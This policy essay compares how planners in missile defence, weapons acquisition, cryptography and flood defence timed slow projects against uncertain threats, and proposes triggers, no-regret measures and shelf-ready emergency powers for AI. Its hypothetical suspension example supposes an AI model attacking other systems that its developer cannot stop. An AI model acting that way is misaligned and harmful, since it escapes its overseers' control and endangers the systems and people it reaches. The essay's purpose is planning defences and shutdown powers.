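The United States installed its first interceptors against North Korean long-range missiles in 2004, 13 years before North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile. Although they were installed early, the interceptors have not been reliable, hitting their targets in only a little over half of their tests. Planners in missile defence, weapons acquisition and cryptography have decades of experience in timing slow projects against uncertain threats, and AI planners could easily repeat some of their mistakes.

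### The missile gap

In August 1958, US intelligence analysts judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962 at the latest. Sputnik, the first satellite, had already shown that Soviet rockets were powerful enough to reach another continent. John F. Kennedy made the resulting "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election. In August 1960, American spy satellites began returning film of Soviet territory, and by September 1961 the analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still above the true number of about four.

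Soviet leaders built few missiles of their first model, which was bulky and slow to fuel, and waited for better ones. The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, but many people took this estimate as a forecast of how many they would build.

The United States meanwhile expanded its own force, partly because of the supposed gap, and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos by 1967. The Soviet Union then built faster and overtook the American total around 1970. Preparing early for an exaggerated threat can therefore help to create a real one. Most safeguards don't carry this risk, since building a vaccine factory doesn't lead a neighbour to make a pathogen. But a government that speeds up its own AI programme because it fears a rival's may well provoke the rival to do the same.

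### The 1995 estimate and the Rumsfeld Commission

In the 1990s, critics accused US analysts of the opposite mistake. The CIA's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995), written to support decisions on missile defence, predicted that no country other than the established nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada before 2010. The analysts also thought the United States would probably detect any new programme many years before deployment.

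The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected to how the analysts had presented this forecast. GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996) found that the main judgment implied complete certainty, although the analysts admitted to substantial uncertainties and gaps in their information. They had also left important assumptions unstated, for example that a country would need about five years of flight tests, and had not explored what would happen if such assumptions proved wrong.

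A planner can't use a forecast of "never before 2010" to set an early date for being ready. If the analysts had given a 10 percent chance of a missile by 2010, a planner who thought each month of being late was nine times as bad as each month of being early would have aimed to be ready by then, and a 12-year programme would have had to start in 1998. Words such as "unlikely" don't help much either. GAO cited a former intelligence official's warning that people might take "a small but significant chance" to mean one in a hundred or one in five.

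A review led by former CIA director Robert Gates supported the forecast in December 1996. According to PBS, Gates told Congress that the analysts had a strong technical case for expecting no such missile from a developing country before 2010.

The Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, chaired by Donald Rumsfeld, reported in July 1998. Its nine members unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire ballistic missiles, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years, and in some cases might have "little or no warning" before deployment.

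Much of the disagreement was about what a new missile power would need. The Commission argued that these countries didn't need the accuracy, reliability or large numbers that the superpowers had wanted, so they could skip much of the usual testing. They could also get technical help from abroad. The 1995 analysts had called foreign assistance a "wild card", and the Commission replied that it was "not a wild card. It is a fact". The Commission also judged that North Korea had deployed a shorter-range missile long before the US government noticed.

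The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded, and their chairman wrote in a letter of 24 August 1998, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Controversies*, that they remained confident of getting the necessary warning. A week later North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. The rocket failed to put its satellite into orbit, but according to the Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?*, the launch made the Commission's findings hard to challenge. By 1999 the intelligence agencies had changed their position. In *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States*, they listed North Korea with Russia and China among the countries most likely to threaten the United States with intercontinental missiles within 15 years.

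North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, so the 1995 forecast was right about its main date, with seven years to spare. The Commission had estimated how quickly a country could act and how little notice it might give, rather than predicting a year, so the long wait doesn't refute it. But anyone who took "within about five years" to mean five years from 1998 was wrong by well over a decade. The same confusion can arise over AI when a company says it could train a dangerous model within a year of deciding to.

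### Three years to develop, three to deploy

The Clinton administration's "3+3" plan of 1996 was an attempt to avoid choosing a deployment date in advance. The Pentagon would spend three years developing a national missile defence. If the threat then justified it, the government could deploy the system within another three years, by 2003. Otherwise engineers would keep improving the design while staying three years from deployment.

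This resembles starting the cheap steps of a safeguard early and postponing the expensive ones. The approach works only if the warning time is longer than the remaining steps take. Suppose a country needs five years to build a missile and hides its decision for the first three. The United States then has two years of warning, and a defence that takes three years to deploy will be a year late.

The three-year figure was also doubtful. GAO's *National Missile Defense* (1997) noted that six years for the whole programme was about half the time that earlier US-based missile defences had taken. In February 1998, a panel led by retired general Larry Welch warned of a "rush to failure" (Cerniello, 1998, *Panel Criticizes U.S. 'Rush' To Deploy Missile Defense Systems*). The panel found that accepting high technical risk to save time usually caused delays, higher costs and even failed programmes (Government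 Executive, 1998).

The Heritage Foundation, which wanted faster deployment, replied that the Navy had fielded its Polaris missile in just under four years. One success shows that a fast programme is possible, but not how often fast programmes succeed. By August 2000, the national missile defence programme was slipping by 20 months every three years, according to the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology*. At that rate, three years of planned work would take almost seven years, and the defence in the example above would be nearly five years late instead of one.

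| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The 3+3 plan allows for deployment by 2003 |
| January 1999 | The Pentagon moves the target to 2005 |
| September 2000 | Clinton leaves the decision to the next president |
| December 2002 | George W. Bush orders deployment to begin in 2004 |
| July 2004 | Crews install the first interceptor in Alaska |
| December 2004 and February 2005 | Interceptors fail to leave their silos in two tests |
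| September 2006 | An interceptor of the deployed type hits a target for the first time |
| July 2017 | North Korea successfully tests an intercontinental missile |

The Arms Control Association reported that Clinton had said he would decide whether to deploy the system based on the technology, the threat, the cost and the effect on national security, including arms control. But the schedule gave him little evidence about the technology. GAO's *Status of the National Missile Defense Program* noted that only three of 19 planned intercept attempts would come before the review meant to inform his decision. One of the three succeeded, and Clinton concluded that he did not have enough confidence in the system to deploy it.

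Bush's administration met its date by installing interceptors before it had finished testing them. It installed the first one less than two years after the order, but it beat the three-year deployment goal only on paper, because more than two further years passed before an interceptor of that type hit a target.

The rush had lasting effects. No intercept test succeeded between December 2008 and June 2014, and in 2019 the Pentagon cancelled a redesigned version of the part that strikes the incoming warhead. Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024) reports that production of a new interceptor, still in development, depends on three intercept tests within two years, although the existing programme has never had more than two successful ones in that length of time.

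Firing several interceptors at each missile helps less if they can fail for the same reason. If each interceptor independently has a 55 percent chance of hitting, four give a 96 percent chance of at least one hit. But if all four share a design fault, they may all miss. AI developers who use several filters in a row have the same problem when they train the filters on similar data.

### How weapons programmes track a threat

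The Pentagon also routinely checks whether a weapon's planned defences are about to become inadequate. Intelligence analysts write a threat report for each major programme and help choose its "critical intelligence parameters", which the Department of Defense's *Intelligence Support to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework (ISTAAF) Guidebook* (2021) defines as foreign capabilities, or levels of them, that could stop an American system from doing its job.

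For example, the designers of a bomber may assume that enemy radar can't detect it from more than 80 kilometres away. The programme names that distance as a critical parameter, and analysts watch for radars approaching that range. If a country fields a radar that can detect the bomber from farther away, the parameter is breached, and the programme manager must convene a board to decide what to change.

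The US Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) requires officials to compare the enemy's expected timeline with the programme's own, and to aim to plan and fund upgrades before a breach can occur. It also requires programmes to design for the threat expected at least ten years after the weapon first becomes usable.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major programmes now expect to take just over 12 years on average from their start to a first usable capability. Analysts advising a new programme may therefore need to forecast enemy weapons 22 years ahead.

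| Major US weapons programmes, July 2026 | Number | Average time to first usable capability |
|---|---|---|
| Already usable | 43 | 132 months |
| Not yet usable, with a published date | 17 | 149 months (expected) |

The real average is probably longer. Six delayed programmes have not set new dates, so GAO could not count them, and several others have postponed tests without moving their final date. The 132-month figure also covers only programmes that succeeded. An Air Force official recommended cancelling a new control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion. The Navy cut a planned class of 20 frigates to two after years of unstable designs. A planner who relies on the average lead time of finished projects ignores the chance that a project will never finish.

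The Pentagon has a faster acquisition route, which should take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it did so with immature technology, and some ended without producing anything that troops could use. GAO recommends developing such technology separately before a programme starts on this route. Administrative work also delays programmes. Patt and Greenwalt found in *Required to Fail* that the former system for approving requirements took more than 800 days before a programme could begin in earnest.

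Organisations that defend against AI could adopt critical parameters without copying the 12-year programmes. For example, a hospital that takes five days to install urgent software patches depends on attackers needing longer than that to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack. The hospital, or the agency that advises it, can set five days as the critical parameter, track how quickly the best models can produce such an attack, and fund faster patching while the models still take two weeks. The parameter describes when a particular defence stops working, so the hospital doesn't have to decide whether a model is "dangerous" in general.

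### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have a simpler rule for a threat that has not yet arrived. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once it has such a computer.

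Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put the timing problem into an inequality. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to switch to new encryption, and z the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. If

x + y > z,

some data will lose its protection while it still needs to be secret.

For example, suppose a health service needs to keep patient records secret for 10 years, takes 8 years to change its systems, and expects a capable quantum computer in 12. Since 10 + 8 is more than 12, it is already too late to protect everything. Records sent during the next two years will be safe for long enough, but those sent between year 2 and year 8 will still be sensitive when the computer arrives. To avoid this, the service would have had to start changing its systems six years ago.

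Starting now still protects everything sent after year 8, and the service can move its most sensitive data first. The inequality is also less demanding for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software. An attacker usually gains nothing by recording a signature today, so x is close to zero, and eight years of work would finish in time. Devices that can't change how they check signatures are an exception, because they remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

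The value of z is uncertain, like a crossing date for AI, but the inequality uses a single value for it. If 12 years is the median estimate and there is a 10 percent chance of a capable computer within 7 years, a cautious health service should use 7. On that assumption, records it sent up to three years ago are already at risk.

### Official deadlines for new encryption

NIST, the US standards agency, began its search for new encryption methods in 2016, when some experts expected a quantum computer able to break widely used encryption within about 20 years. It published its first three standards in August 2024. Taking that long was useful because in 2022 researchers broke SIKE, one of the remaining candidates, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Governments that had adopted SIKE early would have had to replace it, and data encrypted with SIKE alone would have been unprotected until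 they did.

Governments set most of their deadlines before or shortly after the standards were ready:

| Announced | By | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | White House | Remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035 |
| September 2022 | National Security Agency | Switch national security systems in stages, mostly between 2030 and 2033 |
| November 2024 | NIST (draft) | Discourage the weaker common versions of the old methods after 2030, forbid the old methods after 2035 |
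| March 2025 | UK National Cyber Security Centre | Finish plans by 2028, the most important systems by 2031, everything by 2035 |
| June 2025 | EU member states | Begin by the end of 2026, finish high-risk systems by the end of 2030 and most others by 2035 |
| March 2026 | Google | Switch its own systems by 2029 |

Over the same period, researchers reduced their estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take 20 million quantum bits and eight hours. In May 2025, Gidney cut the estimate to fewer than a million quantum bits running for less than a week. In March 2026, Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 could break another common method within minutes. These reductions came from better algorithms and error correction, not from larger machines.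 Computing limits for AI models also go out of date when methods improve.

The 2035 deadline looks less cautious in light of Mosca's inequality. If an organisation uses the old encryption until the end of 2034 to send secrets that must be kept for ten years, it is relying on nobody having a capable quantum computer before the end of 2044. Even with the UK's 2031 date for important systems, the old encryption would have to protect such secrets until 2041. The deadlines are easier to defend if organisations move their long-lived secrets first, as official guidance generally advises.

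Some changes were quick. Google turned on a combination of old and new encryption by default in its Chrome browser in 2024, and by late 2025 more than half of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, used it. A few companies could make that change through software updates. Replacing the chips in bank cards, cars and factory equipment takes far longer, so a single figure for y leaves out most of what a planner needs to know.

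### Applying the precedents to AI

The 3+3 plan is a useful model for AI safeguards if developers make the second stage short enough. In 2025, developers' public warnings gave one to five months of notice. A company with that little notice could not complete the SL5 Task Force's six-month switch to the strongest security in time. Developers can rehearse the second stage to find out how long it takes, which the Pentagon could not easily do with a continental missile defence.

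Mosca's x also has a counterpart in AI, because people keep improving a model after its release, and checking only whether it is dangerous on the day of release leaves out those later gains. Anthropic estimates the gains at roughly 3-fold a year, so a developer that expects two years of them after publishing a model's weights should release it only if it is at least 9-fold below the threshold.

Other parts of these precedents apply poorly to AI because it changes too fast. Pentagon planners look ten years beyond the date a weapon becomes usable. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a defence that takes one year to build and must last two more will have to withstand models that can complete tasks about 200 times as long as today's. No one can specify that threat in detail, so the defence has to be easy to change.

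North Korea's first few missiles could threaten only a few cities, and it needed factories and years to build more. But once someone publishes a model's weights, thousands of people can copy them within days. The threat may therefore never be small enough for a partial defence to handle, and a defence that is only half built by then has to face all the attackers at once.

Governments also have less control over the response than they had in missile defence. A president could order interceptors for the whole country, but patching depends on thousands of hospitals, banks and software companies. However, the developers of the most advanced models are mostly companies subject to domestic law. The United States had to guess at North Korea's plans from satellite pictures and flight tests, while a government can require an AI company to disclose its plans. The company can also postpone the threat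 by training the model later.

The missile gap disappeared from intelligence estimates within about a year because analysts could count launchers in satellite images. Nobody can compile a similar order of battle (a list of an enemy's forces and equipment) for AI. Satellite images can show a data centre and its power supply, but not what the models inside can do. Testing institutes can measure models that companies give them or that anyone can download, but they can't measure those that a foreign laboratory keeps to itself or that criminals have modified in private. Defenders may first learn what such a model can do when someone uses it in an attack.

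## Measures worth taking at any date and policies prepared in advance

Planners who can't tell when a dangerous capability will arrive can still choose measures that are worth taking whatever the date. They can also prepare other measures thoroughly enough that a government or company can put them into effect within days. Flood planners combine both approaches because they can't predict how fast the sea will rise.

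### The no-regret test

Coastal Wiki's *No-regret measures* defines a no-regret measure as one whose benefits outweigh its costs in every plausible future. For example, a water company that repairs leaking pipes saves water now and is better prepared for drought (ClimateXChange, *Examples of ‘no-regret’, ‘low-regret’ and ‘win-win’ adaptation actions*). A low-regret measure may turn out to be unnecessary, but it costs so little that this hardly matters (*Degrees of Change*).

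For AI, a planner can ask whether a measure's benefit exceeds its cost if the dangerous capability arrives in one year, in ten years or never. "Never" is usually the hardest case, because all the benefit must then come from reducing threats that already exist. An early arrival can be harder if it makes the measure obsolete. Suppose a hospital pays £10 million for security software that prevents £3 million of damage a year for five years. The hospital gains £5 million if attackers don't improve, but loses £7 million if new attacks defeat the software after one year.

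The results below are judgements, since nobody has published full costs for these measures.

| Measure | Benefit if the capability never arrives | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching critical software | Prevents attacks that already happen | Staff time, brief interruptions | No-regret |
| Reporting serious AI incidents | Exposes ordinary faults | Paperwork | No-regret for large developers |
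| Whistleblower protection | Exposes fraud and unsafe products | Investigating weak complaints | No-regret |
| Government teams that test AI models | Better checks on AI that the state buys | Specialists' salaries | Low-regret |
| Pandemic surveillance at selected hospitals | Faster diagnosis, warning of natural outbreaks | Equipment and staff | No-regret up to a certain size |
| Data centres secure against the most capable states (SL5) | Some protection of trade secrets | Tens of billions of dollars, slower research | Fails |
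| Permanent ban on open-weight models | Very little | Lost research and products | Fails |

Of the measures that would be useful even if AI never improved again, patching software has the best evidence. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre classed 204 of the 429 cyber incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office. Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), reports in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that two government pilots have since used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments.

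A government testing team is less clearly worth having at any date. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists. If each costs £200,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, the total is a little over £20 million a year. A country that faced no dangerous capabilities could manage with a smaller team, but the wasted money would be minor.

Planners should also apply the test to each extension of a measure. For example, the first 30 hospitals in a surveillance network may detect most outbreaks early, and the next 170 may add only a few days' warning at several times the cost.

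A measure that fails the test may still be a good idea. Suppose an SL5 data centre costs 300 units to build and lasts 15 years. Until the capability arrives, the centre slows research, which loses the owner 10 units a year. After that, it prevents theft worth 100 units a year. Ignoring construction time, the owner gains 1,090 units if the capability arrives in one year, gains 100 if it arrives in ten, and loses 450 if it never arrives. If the capability will arrive either in one year or never, the centre is worth building once the chance of arrival exceeds 29 percent. If it will arrive either in ten years or never, the chance must exceed 82 percent. The owner therefore needs a forecast to decide whether to build, unlike a hospital deciding whether to patch its servers.

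### Why advocates like the label

Almost anyone who wants money for a project can call it no-regret, and the label can help them win support. In climate policy, measures described this way often get more political and community support than those whose value depends on how much the climate changes, according to PANORAMA's *Selection of no-regret adaptation measures*. Definitions of the term also vary. The working definition used by the conservation organisation IUCN (2022) includes actions that don't worsen people's vulnerability or that increase their capacity to adapt. Unless it also limits cost, such a definition would include giving every citizen a free respirator.

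A finance ministry can make the label harder to misuse by asking advocates to write down the "never" case, with costs, and having someone else check the figures. It should also ask why nobody has already adopted a measure that supposedly pays for itself. The measure may have a hidden cost, such as closing an operating theatre while engineers update its computers. Its benefits may also go to people other than the buyer. A hospital pays for its own patches, but its patients and neighbouring hospitals suffer much of the damage from an attack. In that case, a subsidy or a legal duty is reasonable.

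A measure that passes the test isn't necessarily the top priority, because another project may do more good for the same money. Broadly useful measures may also be too weak to stop a crisis. Mengesha and colleagues rated government functions under several decision rules, and getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under most of them. But it was rated able to stop a crisis in 4 percent of scenarios, while the highest share, 32 percent, went to containing a model that people were already using. The ratings are only illustrative, but they suggest that governments also need strong measures that would be too costly or intrusive to use all the time.

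### The parts of a shelf-ready policy

A shelf-ready policy is a rule, plan or contract that officials draft and approve in advance and put into force when a stated condition is met. It needs six parts, illustrated here with a hypothetical power to suspend an AI model that a company hosts on its own computers.

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Two official testing teams confirm that the model is attacking other systems and its developer can't stop it |
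| Person with authority | A named minister, or a named deputy if the minister doesn't answer within an hour |
| Legal power | A law that lets the minister order the suspension and lets the company appeal |
| Money | A fund for hospitals and other essential services that must replace the model |
| Rehearsed procedures | A drill every six months in which the developer suspends a test copy |
| Expiry date | The order ends after 14 days unless Parliament extends it |

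A gap in any of these can make the others useless. If the law is ready but hospitals cannot work without the model, the minister may not dare to use the power it grants.

### Pandemic plans in use

The UK signed standby contracts for pandemic flu vaccine with GSK and Baxter in 2007. The World Health Organization (WHO) activated them by declaring a swine flu pandemic in June 2009, and vaccinations began in October. The government did not have to compete for factory space during the pandemic. But the WHO based its declaration on how far the virus had spread, not on how dangerous it was, and the illness was mild for most people. The GSK contract had no break clause, so the government had to negotiate its way out and still took about 35 million doses, far more than it used. A better contract would have let the government reconsider its order once doctors knew how severe the disease was.

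The UK's pandemic plan did worse in 2020. Influenza had been at the top of the national risk register since 2008, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the preparations did not allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had virtually abandoned its 2011 strategy as soon as the pandemic began. A national exercise in 2016 had shown that the country could not cope with a severe flu pandemic, and officials had not finished acting on the results.

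One useful product of that exercise was a draft emergency bill for pandemic flu, which officials adapted into the Coronavirus Act. Ministers introduced it on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. The legal powers were easier to adapt to a different disease than a detailed strategy was. This is a reason to write AI emergency laws around actions, such as suspending a model or obtaining records from its developer, rather than around one predicted kind of attack.

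### AI emergency plans

China was the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at national level, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy publication. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) describes guidelines from September 2025 that define four levels of severity and divide the response into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. But current Chinese rules mainly concern harmful content and ordinary security. The paper recommends requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to publish if-then commitments, which would provide specific things to watch for in the monitoring phase.

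Wasil, Smith and colleagues proposed in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) that the US federal government borrow methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. The Future Society, a nonprofit, still finds no federal plan for responding to an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In July 2026 two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026)).

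California Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, in 2024. After a series of incidents with AI systems in 2026, he revived the requirement and ordered state agencies to draft new rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Two months later, the state published recommendations for emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI systems that design their own successors (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). A vetoed bill can therefore save time later, although California still has to pass a new law.

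| Plan | Status in December 2026 | Who would act | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's emergency plan and guidelines | Adopted in 2025 | Authorities and AI companies | Few tests for catastrophic risks |
| UK plan for serious incidents with AI agents | In preparation | Not yet announced | Powers and trigger undecided |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Bill before Congress | Secretary of Homeland Security | Lapses in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it |
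| California's shutdown power | Recommendation | The state | No law yet |
| Developers' safety frameworks | In use | Each company's leaders | The company can change them |

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, warned that the British government could not compel technology companies to share information or restrict access to their models in an emergency (TIME). MPs have since backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers close data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). In October 2026 the government said it was considering how to strengthen the bill, for example through reports of near misses.

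It is also unclear who has the authority to declare an AI emergency. In December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders declared one for the United States, although only the president has the power to do so (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticizes the Californian and federal proposals because they don't define what evidence would justify a shutdown and nobody has tested the procedures.

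Incident reports may arrive too late to trigger a model's suspension. California requires them within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York within 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A developer therefore needs permission to suspend its own model before reporting the incident.

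Companies' safety frameworks already contain triggers and procedures, and a company can suspend a model it hosts faster than any government can order it to. Neither companies nor governments can recall open weights that others have downloaded, so shutdown plans are most useful before access is widespread. After that, emergency plans have to focus on the targets of attacks, for example by disconnecting hospital computers or restoring them from backups.

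### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London's flood plan shows how to combine immediate measures with decisions deferred until there is more evidence. The Thames Barrier and more than 300 kilometres of fixed defences protect the city from high tides. Replacing the barrier too early would waste billions of pounds, but a new one takes decades to plan and build.

*Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) explains how planners set a decision point. They choose an indicator, such as sea level, and the value at which the present defences will no longer be good enough. They measure how fast the indicator is changing, estimate when it will reach that value, and count back the years needed for planning and construction. To allow for uncertainty, they take the decision at the early end of the range of estimated dates.

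For example, the trigger for raising defences downstream of the barrier is an extreme water level above 5.24 metres at Southend, on the coast (*An adaptation pathway in action* (2021)). The extreme level is the one with a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year, which planners have to estimate from their measurements. Another indicator is how often the barrier closes. The 2008 plan assumed a limit of 70 closures a year, but planners now aim for an average of no more than 50, to leave time for maintenance.

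The Environment Agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The first full update moved several dates, according to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

| Decision or work | Earlier plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's long-term replacement or upgrade | By 2050 | By 2040 |
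| Time to plan upgrades downstream of the barrier | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

The deadline for the downstream upgrades stayed at 2040, but the longer planning time means work has to begin between 2025 and 2030 instead of in 2035. Monitoring only the sea would not have revealed this change.

The agency is keeping seven options for the barrier open until 2040. The drawback is that local authorities must keep land free for defences that may never be built. Ramsbottom and Reeder also recommend doing some design work early to shorten the lead time, much as the "3+3" missile plan was meant to do. They warn that changes may not show up in measurements until it is too late to respond, so planners need to stay in touch with climate forecasters. The method makes planners less dependent on a forecast for 2100, but they still have to predict sea level over the time it takes to build the defences.

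### The same method for one AI threshold

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals could break into an ordinary hospital network without expert help once open-weight models can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 32 hours. Today's open-weight models can reliably complete two-hour tasks, so task length has to double four times. It has recently doubled every six months, but planners allow for it doubling every four months. A testing institute measures task length every three months.

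If H is the dangerous task length, L the lead time, i the interval between tests and d the doubling time, planners should decide on a measure when models reach

H × 2^(−(L + i)/d).

| Measure | Lead time | Decide when models complete tasks of | Date if doubling takes 4 months | Date if doubling takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch exposed systems and test backups | Short | No trigger needed | Now | Now |
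| Replace machines that can't run new software | 18 months | 0.8 hours | Already passed | Already passed |
| Recruit and train emergency repair teams | 6 months | 6.7 hours | Month 7 | Month 10.5 |
| Prepare to disconnect non-essential systems | 1 month | 16 hours | Month 12 | Month 18 |
| Dangerous level | | 32 hours | Month 16 | Month 24 |

Patching is worthwhile whenever the dangerous capabilities arrive. Under the cautious assumption about their arrival, the hospitals are already late in replacing the old machines, so they should start now and protect the most important ones in the meantime. The last two measures can wait, with their contracts and legal orders prepared in advance.

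If progress slows to one doubling every eight months, the trigger for the repair teams rises from 6.7 hours to almost 15. If a new model jumps from five-hour to 20-hour tasks, it sets off both remaining triggers at once. At a four-month doubling time, the dangerous level would then be less than three months away, and the repair teams would be more than three months late.

Such jumps are a bigger problem for AI than for the Thames. Sea level changes slowly and nobody can hide it, but a developer can release a much stronger model without warning. An AI pathway therefore needs tests every few months, access to models before release, and a fallback for each measure that might be late. The fallback for the repair teams could be a contract to borrow engineers from large software companies.

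### How prepared plans fail

**Plans go out of date.** In the mid-2000s the US government based its list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of them related to terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues report that these fixed scenarios still shaped the list long after the threats had changed. An AI plan could become outdated within months, for example if its trigger is a test that every new model passes. Officials could give the plan an expiry date, so that it lapses unless they have rehearsed it and checked its trigger in the past six months.

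**Officials may hesitate to declare that a trigger has been met.** Guinea confirmed an Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO did not declare an international emergency until August, after more than 900 people had died. The Associated Press later published internal messages showing that officials had worried about angering the affected countries and harming their economies. An official who has to suspend a popular AI model would face similar pressure from its developer and users, and experts may disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

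Governments can reduce this pressure by making cheap steps automatic. A test result could trigger an immediate alert to hospitals and put repair teams on standby while a minister decides whether to suspend the model. Some alerts will be false alarms, so the automatic steps should be easy to reverse.

**Emergency powers can outlast the emergency.** Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and US presidents have renewed it every year since. It expires unless renewed, but a president can renew it without a vote. France ended its 2015 state of emergency after two years, but first it moved several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

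Britain's Coronavirus Act had better limits. Most of its temporary powers were due to expire after two years, and the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to keep them. An AI shutdown law could use shorter periods, since engineers may need only days to find a fault or restrict access to a model. It should also require the government to publish its evidence when a shutdown order ends. Otherwise a minister could use a vague claim of catastrophic risk to punish a company for political reasons without the public being able to tell.
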